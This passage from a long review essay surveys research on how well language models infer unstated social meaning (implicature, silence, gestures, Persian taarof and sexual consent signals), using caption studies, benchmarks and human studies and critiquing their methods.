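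They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The versions varied in size and amount of training data. Larger scale didn't help with position or time order. It helped somewhat with counting and very slightly with negation, where the error rate stayed at about 87%. That is worse than guessing, because the models tended to ignore the word "not". Adding captions translated from other languages didn't solve the problem either, which suggests that people leave out the same things in many languages.

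Changing the instructions given to caption writers worked much better. Kamath and colleagues had people describe 100 photos under different instructions and counted how many captions contained each kind of information.

| Information in the caption | Standard instructions | Instructions asking for all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Number | 23 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
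| Negation | 2 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Time order | 2 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

People can evidently supply this information when asked for it. Just requiring longer captions didn't have the same effect, because people wrote more of what they would have mentioned anyway. Asking for one kind of information didn't lead them to include the other kinds.

There is less evidence that such captions improve models. The researchers couldn't afford to collect them on a large scale, so they gave an existing image-and-text model extra training on 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, about the same share as in the captions written to their instructions. This training raised the model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

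Their finding about scale also applies to one family of models. Commercial models from 2024 did far better on the same tests. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position and 97% on time order, though only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale, better captions or a different kind of training explains the higher scores.

### Descriptions of people

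*Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) tests how writers and models describe people, which is a little closer to social life than colours and captions are. Writers tend to mention a person's race, sexuality or disability when it differs from what they regard as the default. In a 20-billion-word collection of online news, "woman" appeared with the label "Black" more than three times as often as with "white", although most of the news came from the United States, where most people are white. Writers also labelled women "Asian" nearly three times as often as they did men.

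The MARB dataset contains 28,500 sentence templates from the web about "a person", "a woman" or "a man". The researchers inserted descriptors such as "Asian" or "straight" and measured how much less predictable each sentence became for a language model. They tested three models on race and three on sexuality and gender identity. Overall, the descriptors made sentences less predictable, as expected, since people usually leave such details out. But the effect was generally smaller for women than for men. The difference was especially large for "Asian woman", because the models had learned whose race writers tend to mention.

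MARB measures which phrases a model predicts people will write, so this doesn't show that the models were wrong about the population. If people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", a model trained to predict text should predict it more often too. The same model could still answer correctly that bananas are usually yellow, which is the kind of factual question Liu and colleagues asked.

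A language model may portray tacit social behaviour less accurately in a story than when asked about it directly. If a developer has a model write a scene in which someone is rude, the model may follow storytelling conventions and have another character object. If the developer asks how often people object in real life, the model may draw on psychology articles and people's general remarks about keeping quiet, and give a much better answer. A system that learns from simulated conversations would learn the behaviour in the scene, without anyone having asked the model how people behave in real life.

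### How far these tests carry over to social signals

The colour and caption results differ partly because the captions contained hardly any of the relevant words, whereas information about colour was less scarce. "Yellow banana" is underreported, but the fact that bananas are yellow appears in children's books, gardening guides and recipes, often in a full sentence. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may be better at using such longer passages, or at interpreting "most" in a question about most bananas.

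Kamath and colleagues add that colours are easier to learn because they look much the same wherever they occur. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other, but the moments before a game and before an exam look very different. The two studies also used different kinds of models for different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the data.

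Social signals have something in common with both. People state outright, in advice columns and linguistics papers, what a pause before a yes can generally mean, so the colour results give reason to expect large models to do well here. Recognising a reluctant yes in an actual conversation is more like the caption task. The signal is often missing from the record, and it varies from case to case: one person goes quiet, another becomes unusually polite, and a third says "yeah, sure" a little too brightly.

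The colour test is least reassuring about how often people do things. Anyone can look at a banana, and crowdworkers largely agree about its colour. Few people know how often others keep an objection to themselves, because unspoken objections are hard to see and people probably better remember the occasions when somebody spoke up. A large model can correct a bias in text only if the correction is somewhere in its training data. The correct colours nearly always are, but the frequency of unspoken objections may appear only in a few specialised studies.

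### What open training corpora contain

Some developers publish their pretraining text, so researchers can see how much of it started as speech. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) by format, and audio transcripts made up 2.5%. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a different classification on a larger English web collection and found 32 billion tokens of spoken material such as interviews and speeches, or about 1% of the total across the main types of text.

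Neither figure measures everyday conversation. The transcripts that Wettig and colleagues counted include court hearings, films, podcasts and lectures, and much of this material is scripted or edited. Neither study gives a separate figure for subtitles. The share of relaxed talk between friends must be smaller than 2.5%, and could be much smaller.

Still, 2.5% of the corpus comes to 5 billion tokens, while a person who heard 20,000 words a day for 80 years would hear fewer than 600 million words. If models lack experience of conversation, the amount of transcribed speech is unlikely to be the main reason. What transcribers left out is a more likely explanation.

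Developers then filter the text for quality, and filters can select for very different things. Wettig and colleagues compared two popular filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, while DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
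| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Stories, novels, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Pages in any format about family, friends and relationships | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

Quality filters vary in how much human interaction they strip out. FineWeb-Edu cut the share of text about family, friends and relationships by nearly three-quarters, while DCLM-fasttext doubled the share of transcripts and nearly tripled that of fiction and verse. Two models built from the same web crawl could therefore be trained on quite different amounts of dialogue, depending on which filter their developers chose.

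Benchmarks can influence which pages developers choose for training. Wettig and colleagues estimated which mixture of pages would give the best results on two standard tests, one of exam-style knowledge and one of common-sense sentence completion. The predicted mixture contained 0.1% audio transcripts, though pages about family, friends and relationships kept their share. The researchers caution that such predictions are sensitive to noise.

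Myntti and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of text and found that adding spoken material or forum discussion in place of instructions, descriptions and opinion pieces lowered average scores. Narrative text improved performance on questions about social interaction. Only one of their nine benchmarks dealt with social situations, so a developer who followed the average would have a reason to leave out conversation but would learn little about how that affected the model's grasp of social situations.

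Grieve and colleagues distinguish dialects, which depend on people's social background, from registers, which depend on the situation, and a corpus can be short of either. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is widely underrepresented in modern pretraining corpora, and that its share depends heavily on the choice of sources and filters. If its speakers have their own ways of hedging a refusal or showing approval, a model has fewer chances to learn them, even when the corpus includes the kinds of text that preserve such signals well.

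All these figures describe kinds of pages, not social signals. No one seems to have published a count of hesitations, refusals or signs of discomfort in an open pretraining corpus. A rough count could use the method of Kamath and colleagues, who searched for keywords and then checked 100 examples of each kind by hand. Keywords for pauses might include "um", "after a pause" and "didn't answer". Checking by hand would be essential, because only about a fifth of the keyword matches for counting in the two billion web captions involved actual counting. A search for "paused" would similarly find many mentions of paused videos.

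## Controlled tests: can models read silence, gesture and ritual politeness?

Studies of colours and captions give only indirect evidence of how models handle social signals. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers describe a social situation in writing and ask a model what someone meant. The early experiments tested *implicature*, which is meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. For example, if Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he answers "I have to work", he has declined.

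Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested people and models on 600 such replies, each implying yes or no. People got 86.2% right. Without examples, models with pretraining alone got 51 to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 reached 86.5% after seeing five examples with the reasoning written out. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, tested seven kinds of indirect language. The largest models came close to people on some kinds but did worst on humour, irony and evasive answers, and their mistakes were mostly literal readings. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) compared 22 models and found some sensitivity to such cues before post-training, so post-training isn't the only source of the skill.

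### Implied meaning in newer models

Recent models still do worse than people on harder material. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On 144 invented exchanges, GPT-5.4 did best, recognising 81% of the implied meanings, while people recognised 91%. On 50 exchanges from transcripts of real phone calls, the best model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60% and people scored 78%. The other leading models in the comparison did worse than guessing on the phone calls.

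The researchers also checked whether models notice when a speaker takes back an implied meaning. In one call, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker plays golf near home, until they add that the house is taking up time. The best model caught both the hint and its withdrawal in 40% of cases in the phone calls, compared with 72% for people. Listeners need this skill when someone seems to agree and then backs away.

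GPT-5.4 scored 32% here, but that figure is probably too low. The researchers couldn't read its probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If the model answered "true" all ten times both before and after the withdrawal, they recorded no change, even if it had become a little less sure. The comparison also favours humans, because their scores average the ratings of up to five people per item, which smooths out individual errors.

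High scores can also mislead. Several models recognised that "some" implies "not all", but two of them still got every such item right after the researchers removed the sentence containing "some". Those two could have been choosing whatever answer was likely to be true anyway.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question's wording fixed and changed the situation around it. For example, when a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest is asking the host to close it. On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, while people averaged 88%. These scores overstate the usual gap between models and people, because Arai and Ren chose many of these items after people had disagreed with the answers GPT-4o wrote for them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. Arai and Ren also kept only items on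 which at least four of five people agreed, which guarantees people a high score.

In one item that a model got wrong, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who ignored a child's earlier request for louder music asks the child, with a "sheepish expression", to turn the volume down. People took this as a request for less noise, but the model's answer was that the parent was apologising for not considering the child's love of music.

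In these errors, the models read too much into a signal. Reporting bias may be the cause, since a sheepish look in a story usually matters to the plot, but Arai and Ren didn't test this. When they told models to interpret people charitably and not to go beyond the evidence, small models improved a lot and large ones hardly at all.

### Replies without words

Somebody speaks in all of those tests, but *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) also tests replies without words. Eo and Lim wrote 50 everyday scenarios, partly with GPT-4o, and gave each one four different replies: a spoken excuse, silence typed as "...", a facial expression shown as an emoji, and a movement described in brackets, such as "(Points to the broken laptop.)". Models then chose the best of five interpretations.

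One of the silence items is almost the moving-day example. Someone asks whether a second person can spare some time at the weekend to help with a move, and the reply is "...". The five interpretations, slightly shortened, are these:

| Interpretation | Kind of answer | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| B is indirectly turning the request down by deliberately staying silent | Correct answer | Probably |
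| A wants help with moving, which means relocating to a different place | Shares words with the dialogue but misses the point | Yes |
| A wants help with moving, but B has nothing to say and didn't respond | Literal description | Partly |
| B is expressing a positive intention through silence | Misinterpretation | Probably not |
| A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it | Vague description | Yes |

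The models averaged 45% accuracy on silence, 51% on facial expressions and 67% on movements. Guessing would give 20%. Six students who took the same test got 91% of the wordless replies right. When the reply was instead an excuse in words, such as "Oh, my legs hurt" in answer to the moving request, most models did nearly as well as the students.

| | Spoken excuses | Wordless replies |
|---|---|---|
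| Students | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94% | 76% |
| OpenAI o3 | 96% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 37% |

Eo and Lim tried two common ways of getting better answers. Asking models to reason step by step hurt more than it helped. Llama 70B improved, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by over 30 percentage points because its reasoning often led to a literal reading. Showing models a few worked examples first noticeably helped the commercial models, especially o3. Llama 70B also improved, and gained more as the number of examples grew, but the smallest models got slightly worse.

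### What the wordless-reply scores measure

These models rarely interpreted silence as a yes. Eo and Lim sorted the errors of three models and found that more than half were vague descriptions, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." Only 11 to 23% were misinterpretations. If that range holds for GPT-4o, which got 54% of the wordless replies wrong, it misinterpreted roughly 6 to 12% of all the wordless replies.

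Eo and Lim asked about "underlying intent", so a vague description is a poor answer, but it isn't false. They acknowledge that the literal options aren't false either. A cautious reader could reasonably prefer a statement that is certainly true to a guess about someone's motives, particularly when the only evidence is three dots. So the low scores partly reflect a preference for safe answers.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the spoken excuses came with the same kinds of wrong options and most models avoided them. But "my legs hurt" also gives a model an extra clue, since it can match the excuse to an interpretation that mentions one. Strangely, a tiny Llama model beat GPT-4o on spoken excuses by 14 points. Few people who have used both would say the small one understands conversation better, so differences in how models pick among options probably matter.

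The gains from worked examples are ambiguous for a similar reason. A model might learn from the examples what silence means, or only which sort of answer the researchers want. Ruis and colleagues separated these possibilities in their own test by giving two models examples with randomly assigned answers. Accuracy didn't drop, which suggests that the examples had mainly clarified the format. The same check on the wordless replies would be useful and easy to run.

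Three dots also can't show how long a silence lasts, and length is much of what makes a pause informative. In a chat window, people often type "..." to express disbelief or exasperation, so it is a written sign with its own conventions. Emoji are written signs too, and a rolling-eyes emoji is far less ambiguous than a real glance at the ceiling. Eo and Lim deliberately left out pitch and loudness because these usually accompany words. The test therefore measures how well models interpret written stand-ins for silence and gesture. The movements were the easiest items and also had the fullest descriptions in words.

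The answer key treats every silence as deliberate. Eo and Lim made this explicit by telling models to assume that both people "faithfully engage in the conversation". When they dropped that sentence, the four models they retested did worse, which Eo and Lim take as a sign that real conversations would be harder. The scores may instead have fallen because the answer key is less reliable without that assumption. Someone who doesn't answer a message about moving house may be asleep, and silences of a second or more after a question were ordinary among the Garrwa speakers in Gardner and Mushin's recordings. It often makes sense to repeat an unanswered request, but none of the five options allows for that.

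The human baseline comes from only six students. They were from the United States, Korea, Vietnam and Bangladesh, and they agreed with one another fairly well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their shared reading of these silences is some evidence that the answer key reflects more than a local custom, although all six were university students proficient in English. With only 50 items of each kind, a single model's score on silence has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

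The newest models in the study, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, date from the first half of 2025. There appear to be no published results on this test for the leading models of late 2026, so the study's scores are not evidence of how well those models read wordless replies.

### When the first no is a ritual

*Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people say things both sides know not to take literally. A taxi driver in Iran may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. A foreign passenger might say thank you and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the courtesy and insist on paying. People also turn down a cup of tea before accepting it, offer again after a refusal, and play down compliments. A first offer or refusal is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants, and apparent reluctance may not be real.

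*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of taarof, or Persian ritual politeness, with 450 role-play scenes. Each scene gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model has to reply in character. In one, a boss in an Iranian office gets up for coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. In about 30% of the scenes, taarof would be out of place. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, a refusal could look disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation written for that scene, and agreed with human judgments in 94% of a sample of 50.

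The researchers tested five models from around 2024 and three groups of 11 people. Heritage speakers have a family connection to the language but live outside the culture.

| | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34 to 42% | 76 to 93% |

The models performed about as well as people who hadn't grown up with the custom. Those people can presumably read silence and hesitation in their own culture, so the low scores seem to reflect unfamiliarity with a local practice, or a habit of answering as an English speaker would, rather than a general inability to deal with indirectness.

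Translating the same scenes into Persian raised every model's accuracy in those that call for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2 points and Llama 3 8B gained 12.8. Translation doesn't explain the custom or change what a model learned in training, so the larger models must already have learned a good deal about taarof and failed to apply it in English, even though the English prompts said that the scene was in Iran. Removing the mention of Iran made little difference to the three largest models' results, which suggests that they had made little use of it.

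PaLM likewise needed worked examples to show what it knew about colours. The result also fits the view of Grieve and colleagues that a model represents particular varieties of language. A model that has read Persian conversations may have learned how people refuse tea in Persian without connecting this to how an Iranian would do so in English. The gain would then be weaker evidence of understanding than it first seems, since a model could produce the customary phrases because they are common in Persian text, without working out from the scene that the offer is a courtesy.

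Extra training on Persian text didn't necessarily help either. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with such training, scored 40.7% on the English prompts, slightly below the original model. The models did best on gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette include a similar first refusal, so there are more written examples. They did worst on requests and compliments.

### Politeness without taarof

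A model can be courteous and still get taarof wrong. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, Intel's automatic politeness classifier. It labelled 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% followed Persian custom, so at least 42.8% broke that custom despite being labelled polite. "Thank you so much" is a friendly answer to the taxi driver, but the passenger still hasn't paid. If a developer used such a classifier to score answers in post-training, it would reward this reply.

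Teaching Llama 3 the custom itself worked well. With 12 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on the scenes that call for taarof rose from 37.2% to 57.6%. Further training on examples of good replies gave 59.0%, and training on pairs of better and worse replies, a method called direct preference optimisation, gave 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. The training used 532 examples, a tiny number compared with pretraining.

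A model could score well on those scenes by refusing everything. The test also included 27 scenes where taarof is out of place, and judging by the percentages, the model got 17 of these right before the preference training and 19 afterwards. It evidently hadn't learned to refuse everything, but two extra scenes are too few to show that it had learned when not to refuse. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and then judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's version of taarof.

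Some correct answers were also based on bad reasoning. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of scenes when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man. When a woman asked it to let her pay for dinner, it replied that custom required the man to pay, although the norm in that scene applies to both sexes and the model's character had no assigned gender. Some of the non-Iranian participants reasoned the same way.

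One TaarofBench scene shows how far a custom can be from what a person wants. A host has offered chocolate several times to a guest who is full, and now says, "I won't take no for an answer." According to the answer key, the guest should accept the chocolate out of respect, even without intending to eat it. One non-Iranian participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!", which counts as an error even though it clearly states a preference. TaarofBench measures whether a reply follows the custom. To determine what the guest wants, a system would need information about both the custom and the guest, and would have to allow for Iranians who are tired of taarof or really are full.

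The role-plays also stop after one reply, whereas taarof usually takes several rounds of offering and refusing. A third refusal may be sincere even if the first was not, and a one-turn test can't show whether a model would notice the difference. As with the wordless replies, nobody seems to have published TaarofBench scores for the models of late 2026.

### Choosing body language that contradicts the words

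Interpreting a signal and producing one both depend on knowing which looks and gestures go with which feelings. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) tested producing signals in *When Words and Bodies Disagree*. They work on virtual humans, the animated characters that trainee counsellors and others practise with. A virtual patient who says "I'm fine" is more useful for training if the face sometimes suggests otherwise.

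The researchers used 18 short scenes, each ending in a line that the speaker's body language would probably contradict. In one, someone in a coffee shop has just told their best friend that they are moving across the country in two weeks. The friend says, "I'm really happy for you." Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose facial movements, gaze, head movements and tone of voice for that last line, and to state whether they matched the words. The researchers varied how much of the scene the model could see.

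| What the model saw | Scenes where it chose a mismatch |
|---|---|
| The last line only | 4 of 18 |
| The line and the preceding dialogue | 12 of 18 |
| The above, plus the relationship and the situation | 16 of 18 |
| The above, plus an instruction naming the kind of mismatch | 18 of 18 |

When the model saw only the words, it mostly took them at face value. When it also saw the rest of the scene, it inferred their hidden meaning, even though no pause or glance was described. It tended to make characters look away when they were trying to hide a feeling and look straight at the other person when they were being ironic. Looking away to hide a feeling fits the eye-tracking research in which people looked away before an unwelcome answer.

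The researchers animated some of these choices and showed them to three separate groups of people. In the first study, 49 people compared two videos of a colleague saying "Got it, thanks. Just in time." One version was sincere and the other sarcastic, and 43 people judged the sincere one to have the more positive attitude. For a mother who tells her son "We need to work on these grades", 46 of the 49 chose the version with warm body language. In the second study, 39 people rated emotions, and their ratings followed the same pattern. One participant noticed that the sarcastic speaker's words "contradict her facial expression". Warm body language also made the mother's words seem more positive.

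A third group of 57 people rated how far they agreed that a speaker was being sarcastic, softening a message or accidentally revealing a feeling. Ratings for all three rose when the speaker's body language contradicted the words, so the model's choices had the intended effect. The effect was moderate, though: agreement that the sarcastic speaker was being sarcastic or teasing rose from 1.98 to 2.99 on a five-point scale, about the neutral midpoint. The task was harder than it would be in life because the viewers had no background to the scene and the animation software couldn't reproduce the tone of voice the model had chosen.

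This is good evidence that at least one 2026 model knows a lot about how body language changes what words mean, so the low scores on wordless replies are unlikely to come from a general ignorance of non-verbal signals. It doesn't show that the model can tell when there is no hidden feeling. Every scene called for a contradiction, and the instructions mentioned that words and body might disagree, so a model that saw hidden feelings everywhere would have done just as well. Arai and Ren found that other models tended to read condescension into an offer to carry the shopping, which is a reason to include scenes in which people mean what they say.

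The model did worst on scenes of softened criticism. Even with the full context, it chose warm body language for only one of the three, and in the other two it matched a stern face to stern words. Viewers also found softening the hardest function to recognise.

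## Studies of sexual consent, with people and with models

Misreading hesitation has more serious consequences in sex than in a request for help moving house, because it can result in an assault. Researchers have studied for decades how people show and recognise willingness to have sex. Much of their work concerns whether people who go ahead despite a refusal do so because they failed to understand it, a question that also arises for language models.

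### Refusing without saying no

Courses meant to prevent date rape have often taught young women to say no plainly, repeat it, and give no reasons. In *Just say no?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) object that hardly anyone refuses anything this way. They ran focus groups with 58 female school and university students and compared the students' accounts with conversation analysts' findings from recordings of ordinary invitations. Few students said they felt able to say no clearly and directly, and fewer still described having done it. One said it "just doesn't seem right to say no" once an encounter has begun.

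Psychologists had attributed young women's difficulty refusing sex to low self-esteem or a lack of assertiveness. Kitzinger and Frith point out that people find it awkward to refuse almost anything, including coffee. The young women in their study described refusing sex much as people refuse other things, although training manuals told them not to refuse that way.

| Part of the refusal | Ordinary invitations | Young women on refusing sex | Advice in refusal training |
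|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | "It'd be great" | "It's very flattering of you to ask" | Avoid "I really like you but I'm not sure" |
| Excuse | "We promised Carol already" | A headache, tiredness, illness | Give no explanation |
| Putting it off | "Not today, but tomorrow" | "I'm not ready yet; can we wait a while?" | Avoid "Not now, can't we wait?" |

The young women preferred excuses that said they couldn't have sex, rather than that they didn't want to, much like Bea's excuse that she had to stay near the phone. They talked a lot about claiming to be on their period because, as one of them put it, this "would stop the boy from blaming you".

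Kitzinger and Frith conclude that a woman shouldn't have to say "no" for her refusal to be understood. In recordings of over 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen, parents often refused without using the word. Even a yes can come across as a refusal. In another recording, someone asks, "Will you call him tonight for me?", hears "Yeah", waits a moment, and then says "Please", as if the answer had been no. Kitzinger and Frith argue that a man who understands such signals everywhere else can't plausibly claim to miss them in a sexual partner. On this account, some men know how people refuse and notice when a partner does, but they don't like being refused and lack the disposition to act on it. Insisting on a clear no may even help these men, Kitzinger and Frith add, because it implies that every other kind of refusal is open to doubt.

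They also say that a no isn't always sufficient, and cite surveys in which about 40% of female American undergraduates reported having told a date they didn't want sex when they intended to have it. That figure includes women who did this only once and meant every other no, so it gives no reason to think that 40% of refusals are insincere. A model that learned the statistic without this distinction could draw a dangerous conclusion from it.

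The argument has some gaps. The recordings are of people discussing dinners and phone calls, and Kitzinger and Frith knew of no research that had recorded people accepting or refusing sex. They suggest that a pause of 0.2 seconds is often enough to imply a refusal, though that is about the average gap between turns in conversation. They also argue that men understand these refusals, but they couldn't show this because they had spoken only to women.

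O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006), in *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, took up that last point in two focus groups with young men. The men recognised verbal refusals that didn't contain the word "no", as well as very subtle non-verbal ones. Two groups are a small sample, and men who can describe a refusal in a calm discussion may still overlook or ignore one when they want the answer to be yes. But the finding is evidence against the idea that young men in general don't understand indirect refusals.

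In most areas of tacit behaviour, researchers can check written accounts against audio or video. Researchers who study sexual consent lack such recordings, so they depend almost entirely on what people say and write afterwards, or on reactions to invented stories. The kind of evidence available to a model trained on text is therefore not much worse than theirs, although they can also draw on their own lives.

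### When nobody responds

Willis, Murray and Jozkowski (2021), in *Sexual Consent in Committed Relationships*, distinguish a person's inner willingness, the signals they give, and how the partner interprets those signals. The signals can be verbal or non-verbal, and each kind can be direct or indirect. Asking a partner to get a condom, for instance, is an indirect verbal signal. Earlier researchers had added a fifth category, "no response", for people who let sexual activity happen without resisting or saying anything.

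Willis and colleagues cite research showing that people use non-verbal signals more often than verbal ones, and that they commonly take "no response" as consent. But Willis and colleagues say nobody should infer consent from passivity, because it doesn't reliably reflect willingness. Anduze, Shaw and colleagues (2024) likewise warn that men can misread a woman's passive response as consent. Their study, *Men's Perception of Women's Passive Sexual Responses Impacts Their Decision-Making*, used simulated casual encounters.

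This seems to conflict with the claim that people routinely hear silence as a refusal. The difference may be that the silence in the phone calls follows a question, so the person who asked is waiting for an answer and notices when none comes. If one person starts touching another without asking, the lack of a reply may not stand out. A man who would notice a one-second pause after a dinner invitation could then take stillness for agreement. If so, a model can't apply what it knows about pauses in conversation and would have to learn separately that "she didn't stop me" is weak evidence of anything.

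### How well partners read each other

Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study challenges the idea that sexual consent is widely misinterpreted*, reports on two studies by Xin Shi and Emily Impett of established mixed-gender couples in China. In the first, partners in 235 couples separately described their most recent sexual encounter, rating how willing and comfortable they had felt and how willing they thought their partner had been. In the second, 103 couples answered questions every night for 21 days, which gave the researchers about 1,650 days with sexual activity to analyse.

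Both men and women were good at telling when their partners felt more willing, and their errors were small. Women slightly overestimated their partners' willingness in both studies, while men showed no consistent bias in the first and slightly underestimated it in the second. This doesn't fit the stereotype that men overestimate women's interest. People also projected their own feelings onto their partners, so those who were keen tended to assume that their partner was too. *Are you Coming on to me?*, an earlier pair of studies on how couples perceive each other's sexual advances, also found strong evidence that partners track each other's behaviour.

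These findings are weak evidence about the cases that cause most concern. The Chinese couples were in exclusive relationships, and both partners had agreed to take part. A couple in which one person regularly overrides the other is probably less likely to volunteer. The researchers also analysed only occasions on which the couple had sex, so the data leave out evenings when one partner declined and the other accepted it. And good tracking means only that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a partner could still miss the one night when the other person didn't want to have sex.

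Memory is also a problem. Willis and colleagues asked 37 couples when they had last had sex, with the partners sitting back to back at separate computers. The researchers excluded eight couples from part of the analysis because the partners were describing different occasions, even though adjacent dates counted as a match.

Long-term partners also have information that nobody else has. According to earlier work by Willis and Jozkowski, people with a longer sexual history together rely less on active signals and more on context, such as the relationship itself. An outsider with a complete record of one evening might not be able to tell how the partners judged consent. A language model is also an outsider, and it usually has only one partner's account.

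### The taught standard and what people do

Official definitions of sexual consent leave little room for intuition. The State University of New York defines affirmative consent as a "knowing, voluntary, and mutual decision among all participants to engage in sexual activity". Laws and school programmes in many countries now call for explicit agreement throughout an encounter, according to *When Consent Meets Reality*, an article from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. However, American school health standards rarely mention sexual consent explicitly, according to an analysis described in In-Mind's *Nuances of sexual consent*.

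The Columbia article summarises interviews with 35 men aged 18 to 32, recruited through advertisements at the University of Melbourne. In the resulting paper, Forrest et al. report that the men consistently gave the conventional definition of consent (free, ongoing and explicit) but struggled to apply it. Most found asking for consent in words awkward, unnecessary or disruptive. Some called it "box-ticking" that didn't necessarily show real desire.

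All the men in the study described inferring consent from several signals at once, which the researchers call "multi-factor authentication", after login systems that require more than a password. The most important factor was mutuality, meaning that each person responded to the other and took things further. They combined this with trust, timing and place, and sometimes checked verbally when the other signals were unclear. They didn't treat revealing clothes or drinking as signs of consent, and many said intoxication made them less sure of it.

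The men may have described themselves as more careful than they are, especially since the interviewer was a woman. Most of them talked about ongoing relationships, so the interviews are less informative about first encounters, when the signals are least familiar. In *Sexual consent amongst young men who have sex with women*, a British thesis on men aged 18 to 25, Harle (2025) found a similar gap and described explicit, affirmative consent as a widely shared but theoretical ideal.

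### What models say, and how they judge cases

Chatbots fluently repeat the standard of consent that people are taught. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 studies, 13 of which tested how general-purpose chatbots and voice assistants respond to questions about partner violence or sexual violence. In one from 2023, ChatGPT defined consent as clear, enthusiastic and freely given. It said that non-verbal cues may show interest but should never replace explicit verbal confirmation, and that people should stop if the other person hesitates or seems uncomfortable. When alcohol is involved, it called for explicit, sober consent. Snapchat's My AI gave shorter answers with much the same message, and only about 20% of them mentioned non-verbal cues.

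A model could give these answers because official definitions are common in its training text, because post-training rewarded caution, or both. Either way, someone who relied on My AI to learn how people usually show willingness would get an incomplete account.

Models have also recognised abuse well when a story states the facts plainly. In another study covered by the review, GPT-4 and a group of Israeli teachers judged five stories, four of them about sexual abuse. GPT-4 recognised online grooming as abuse, while only 16.3% of the teachers did. In the one consensual story, 21.6% of the teachers saw abuse and GPT-4 didn't. An older model, GPT-3.5, saw abuse in that story half the time.

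Vowels and Marcantonio (2025), in *Exploring How Large Language Models Understand Sexual Communication in Hypothetical Sexual Situations*, tested harder cases. They wrote seven scenarios that varied the circumstances and what the characters communicated, and gave them to ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral Large and Llama 3. Each model had to decide whether the encounter was consensual and explain its answer. Eight experts in gender-based violence judged the same scenarios.

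When a character clearly said yes or no, the models agreed with the experts. The two groups disagreed about intoxication and, according to the 2026 review, about regret and sexual compliance, which means going along with sex one doesn't want. The models often called such encounters consensual because of what the characters had explicitly said or done, while the experts put more weight on discomfort, differences in power and possible coercion.

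A gap in the written record doesn't explain this failure well, though critics of text-trained models would predict a failure like it. The relevant facts were written in the scenarios, but the models gave them too little weight. ChatGPT had also answered that consent must be sober and explicit when researchers asked about it in general terms. This difference between general answers and judgments about scenarios loosely resembles the one among the Melbourne men, who could recite the definition of consent but had trouble applying it. The comparison between the two model studies is limited because they used different questions and probably different model versions. By their own account, the men seem to have been more cautious about alcohol than the models were.

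Seven scenarios can't establish much. A model that agreed with the experts on 80% of all such cases would still match them on all seven about one time in five. Only some of the seven involved alcohol, so the disagreement over intoxication may depend on just one or two scenarios. The four models also aren't independent tests, because their developers trained them on overlapping text from the web.

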